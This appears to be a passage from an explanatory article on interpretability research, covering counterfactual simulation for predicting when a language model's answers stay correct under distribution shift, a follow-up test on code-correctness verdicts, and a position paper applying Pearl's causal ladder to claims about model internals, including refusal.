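4. They go back to a prompt that they know the model answers correctly, replace its activations at that place with the recorded ones, and let the model finish.
5. They check whether the model now gives the name that the simple causal model implies, repeat this with other known prompts, and average the results.

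Suppose that the new prompt has Chinese names and that the model answers with the second one. A known prompt reads "Then, Anna and Tom were working at the school. Tom decided to give a cup to", which the model normally completes with "Anna", the first name. After the replacement, it should answer "Tom". With k known prompts, the score is

score = (number of known prompts that now give the expected answer) / k

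so if 19 out of 20 do, the score is 0.95. The idea is that a model which reaches an answer by its usual method will leave a clear "first" or "second" in the usual place, and this value will work in other prompts too. If the value has little effect there, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and Huang and colleagues expect such answers to be less reliable.

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 changed settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table gives the results for six of the settings. For output confidence, it shows the best of the four versions tested.

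| Change | Output confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Probe on features with no causal role | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.556 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
| Cities: Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Cities: unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.931 |
| Exam: extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
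| Harry Potter: new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Using a model's internal variables did not by itself ensure good predictions in new settings. On ordinary price questions, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. The probe's score fell to 0.627 with a different currency, and to 0.444, worse than guessing, in the names task with new wording. Probes on features with no causal role in the task also did poorly in most of the changed settings. A probe can use any feature that happens to correlate with correct answers in its training examples, and there are many such features. Huang and colleagues found that few of them remained informative after a change, and that most of those few had a causal effect on the answer.

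Confidence did well when the change was mild. In one version of the cities task, the prompt gave two examples from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly changed, and the best confidence measure scored 0.933, against 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. When they came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the confidence measure's score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

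### What the method leaves out

Counterfactual simulation predicts only whether an answer is right. When it gives a low score, we still don't know what the model will get wrong or how. We also can't use it until the model has processed the new prompt, because it needs the activations. The repairer could predict what the traveller's coin would do before anyone put it in the machine, while Huang and colleagues were more like someone watching the coin on the rails and predicting whether it would reach the cash box. Their method is useful for deciding which answers to check, but developers often want to know how a model will behave before they use it somewhere new.

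Researchers also have to know at least part of the mechanism. Earlier studies had worked out what the model does for names and prices. But the exam questions cover subjects from law to algebra, and Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for picking an option from a list. On ordinary exam questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues suggest that confidence works well when a task mostly requires memory and has a limited set of possible answers.

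All the changes left the task itself the same. Since the method tests for the usual mechanism, it provides little information about a setting that requires a different one. It may also give a low score to a correct answer that the model reached in another way.

The main results come from one model. Huang and colleagues tried the cities task on a model with 13 billion weights, but only with ordinary prompts. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 in that test, and confidence scored 0.649. They did not try the task on a model with 70 billion weights because that would have taken too much computing.

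### A newer test on computer code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied the same methods to two other models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs to solve assigned problems, then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. These answers were unreliable, so it would help to know which ones to trust.

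Campos and colleagues searched each model for a small set of axes that controlled the verdict. They fitted their methods to programs in one language, such as Python, and tested them on programs in another, such as Java. They also fitted the methods to a collection of programming puzzles and tested them on a collection of practical tasks. The table shows how well each method predicted whether a verdict was right, again measured by AUC-ROC. A *value probe* reads the activations along the axes without making any replacements.

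| Method | Qwen3-Coder: new language | gpt-oss: new language | Qwen3-Coder: from puzzles to practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 | 0.552 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.480 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.453 |
| Value probe | 0.728 | 0.646 | 0.485 |

With Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods kept their advantage when the language changed. The value probe beat the best other method by about 0.04 on average, which is too large a difference to be explained by chance. Probes on randomly chosen sets of six axes did much worse than probes on the six that the search had found. But with gpt-oss, neither causal method was clearly better than an ordinary probe. When Qwen3-Coder was tested on practical tasks instead of puzzles, both causal methods did slightly worse than guessing.

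Most of the methods' success came from identifying problems on which the model tended to judge badly, rather than wrong verdicts on individual programs. Among programs for the same problem, the trained methods told right verdicts from wrong ones only about 62% of the time with Qwen3-Coder in a new language.

In gpt-oss, the axes that best controlled the verdict did not help predict whether it was right. In some layers, swapping activations along these axes changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a value probe on them predicted correctness in a new language no better than a probe on random axes. This is possible because a model can represent "Yes" just as strongly when "Yes" is wrong. In earlier tests by Huang and colleagues, axes that gave more control were generally better for prediction, but not once control was nearly perfect. Some axes in early layers had strong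 effects but predicted little, probably because the model computes those values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many findings about the insides of models fail to generalise because researchers draw stronger conclusions than their evidence supports. They sort questions with Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't answer a question on a higher one without further assumptions.

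Their main example is how a language model comes to refuse harmful requests. Let y be whether the model refuses and h its activations in some layer. On the rung of association, researchers ask whether the activations go with refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If so, someone can tell from this layer whether the model is likely to refuse. It doesn't follow that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer might detect something that affects both the layer and the refusal.

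On the rung of intervention, researchers replace the activations with others, h̃, and see whether the model refuses more or less often. They compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

A difference shows that this replacement affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that refusal has no other mechanism, or that the replacement will also work against a new kind of jailbreak.

Counterfactual questions concern one particular case. For example, if a prompt has got round a model's safeguards, researchers may ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. Even a correct answer applies only to that run. To extend it to other prompts, they would need an account of how refusal works.

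So a finding on a higher rung of the ladder doesn't automatically hold in a new setting, because a finding on any rung can fail on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The ladder does separate two questions that are easily confused: whether a feature affects the model's behaviour at all, and where else it will do so. The second is the problem of transporting a result from one population to another, and Joshi and colleagues suggest applying the formal conditions for that problem here. They leave open whether researchers could use those conditions to work out in advance which prompts a change to a model will affect.

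They also stress that showing a part is sufficient for a behaviour doesn't show that it is necessary. Even if replacing the activations in one part of a model changes its output, other parts may be able to perform the same function. This matters for prediction because a model might use some parts for the prompts researchers tried and others in a new setting.

Several findings suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Miller and others on *circuits*, sets of connected parts of a network that together perform some task. In that work, circuits that seemed to account for a behaviour proved brittle when the inputs changed. Joshi and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers edited a fact stored in a model, but the model gave the old answer when the question was rephrased. Barez and colleagues likewise think it is unclear whether current methods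 for studying a model's mechanisms are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. The wording of roughly half the claims could suggest a higher rung than the method had reached. For example, a researcher might write that a part "encodes" a concept after showing only that changing the part affects the output. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a pilot study and accept that such words may just be a convention of the field. The count therefore shows how easily readers could be misled, but it does not show that half of the findings are wrong.

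Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, take a more practical view and propose judging methods by how well they do on test tasks that resemble the real goal, whether or not anyone has found the true internal variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on that task but fail elsewhere. The results on code support this. Someone who tested Qwen3-Coder only on new programming languages would have had good reason to trust the axes that control its verdicts, but those axes would have been worthless for the practical tasks.
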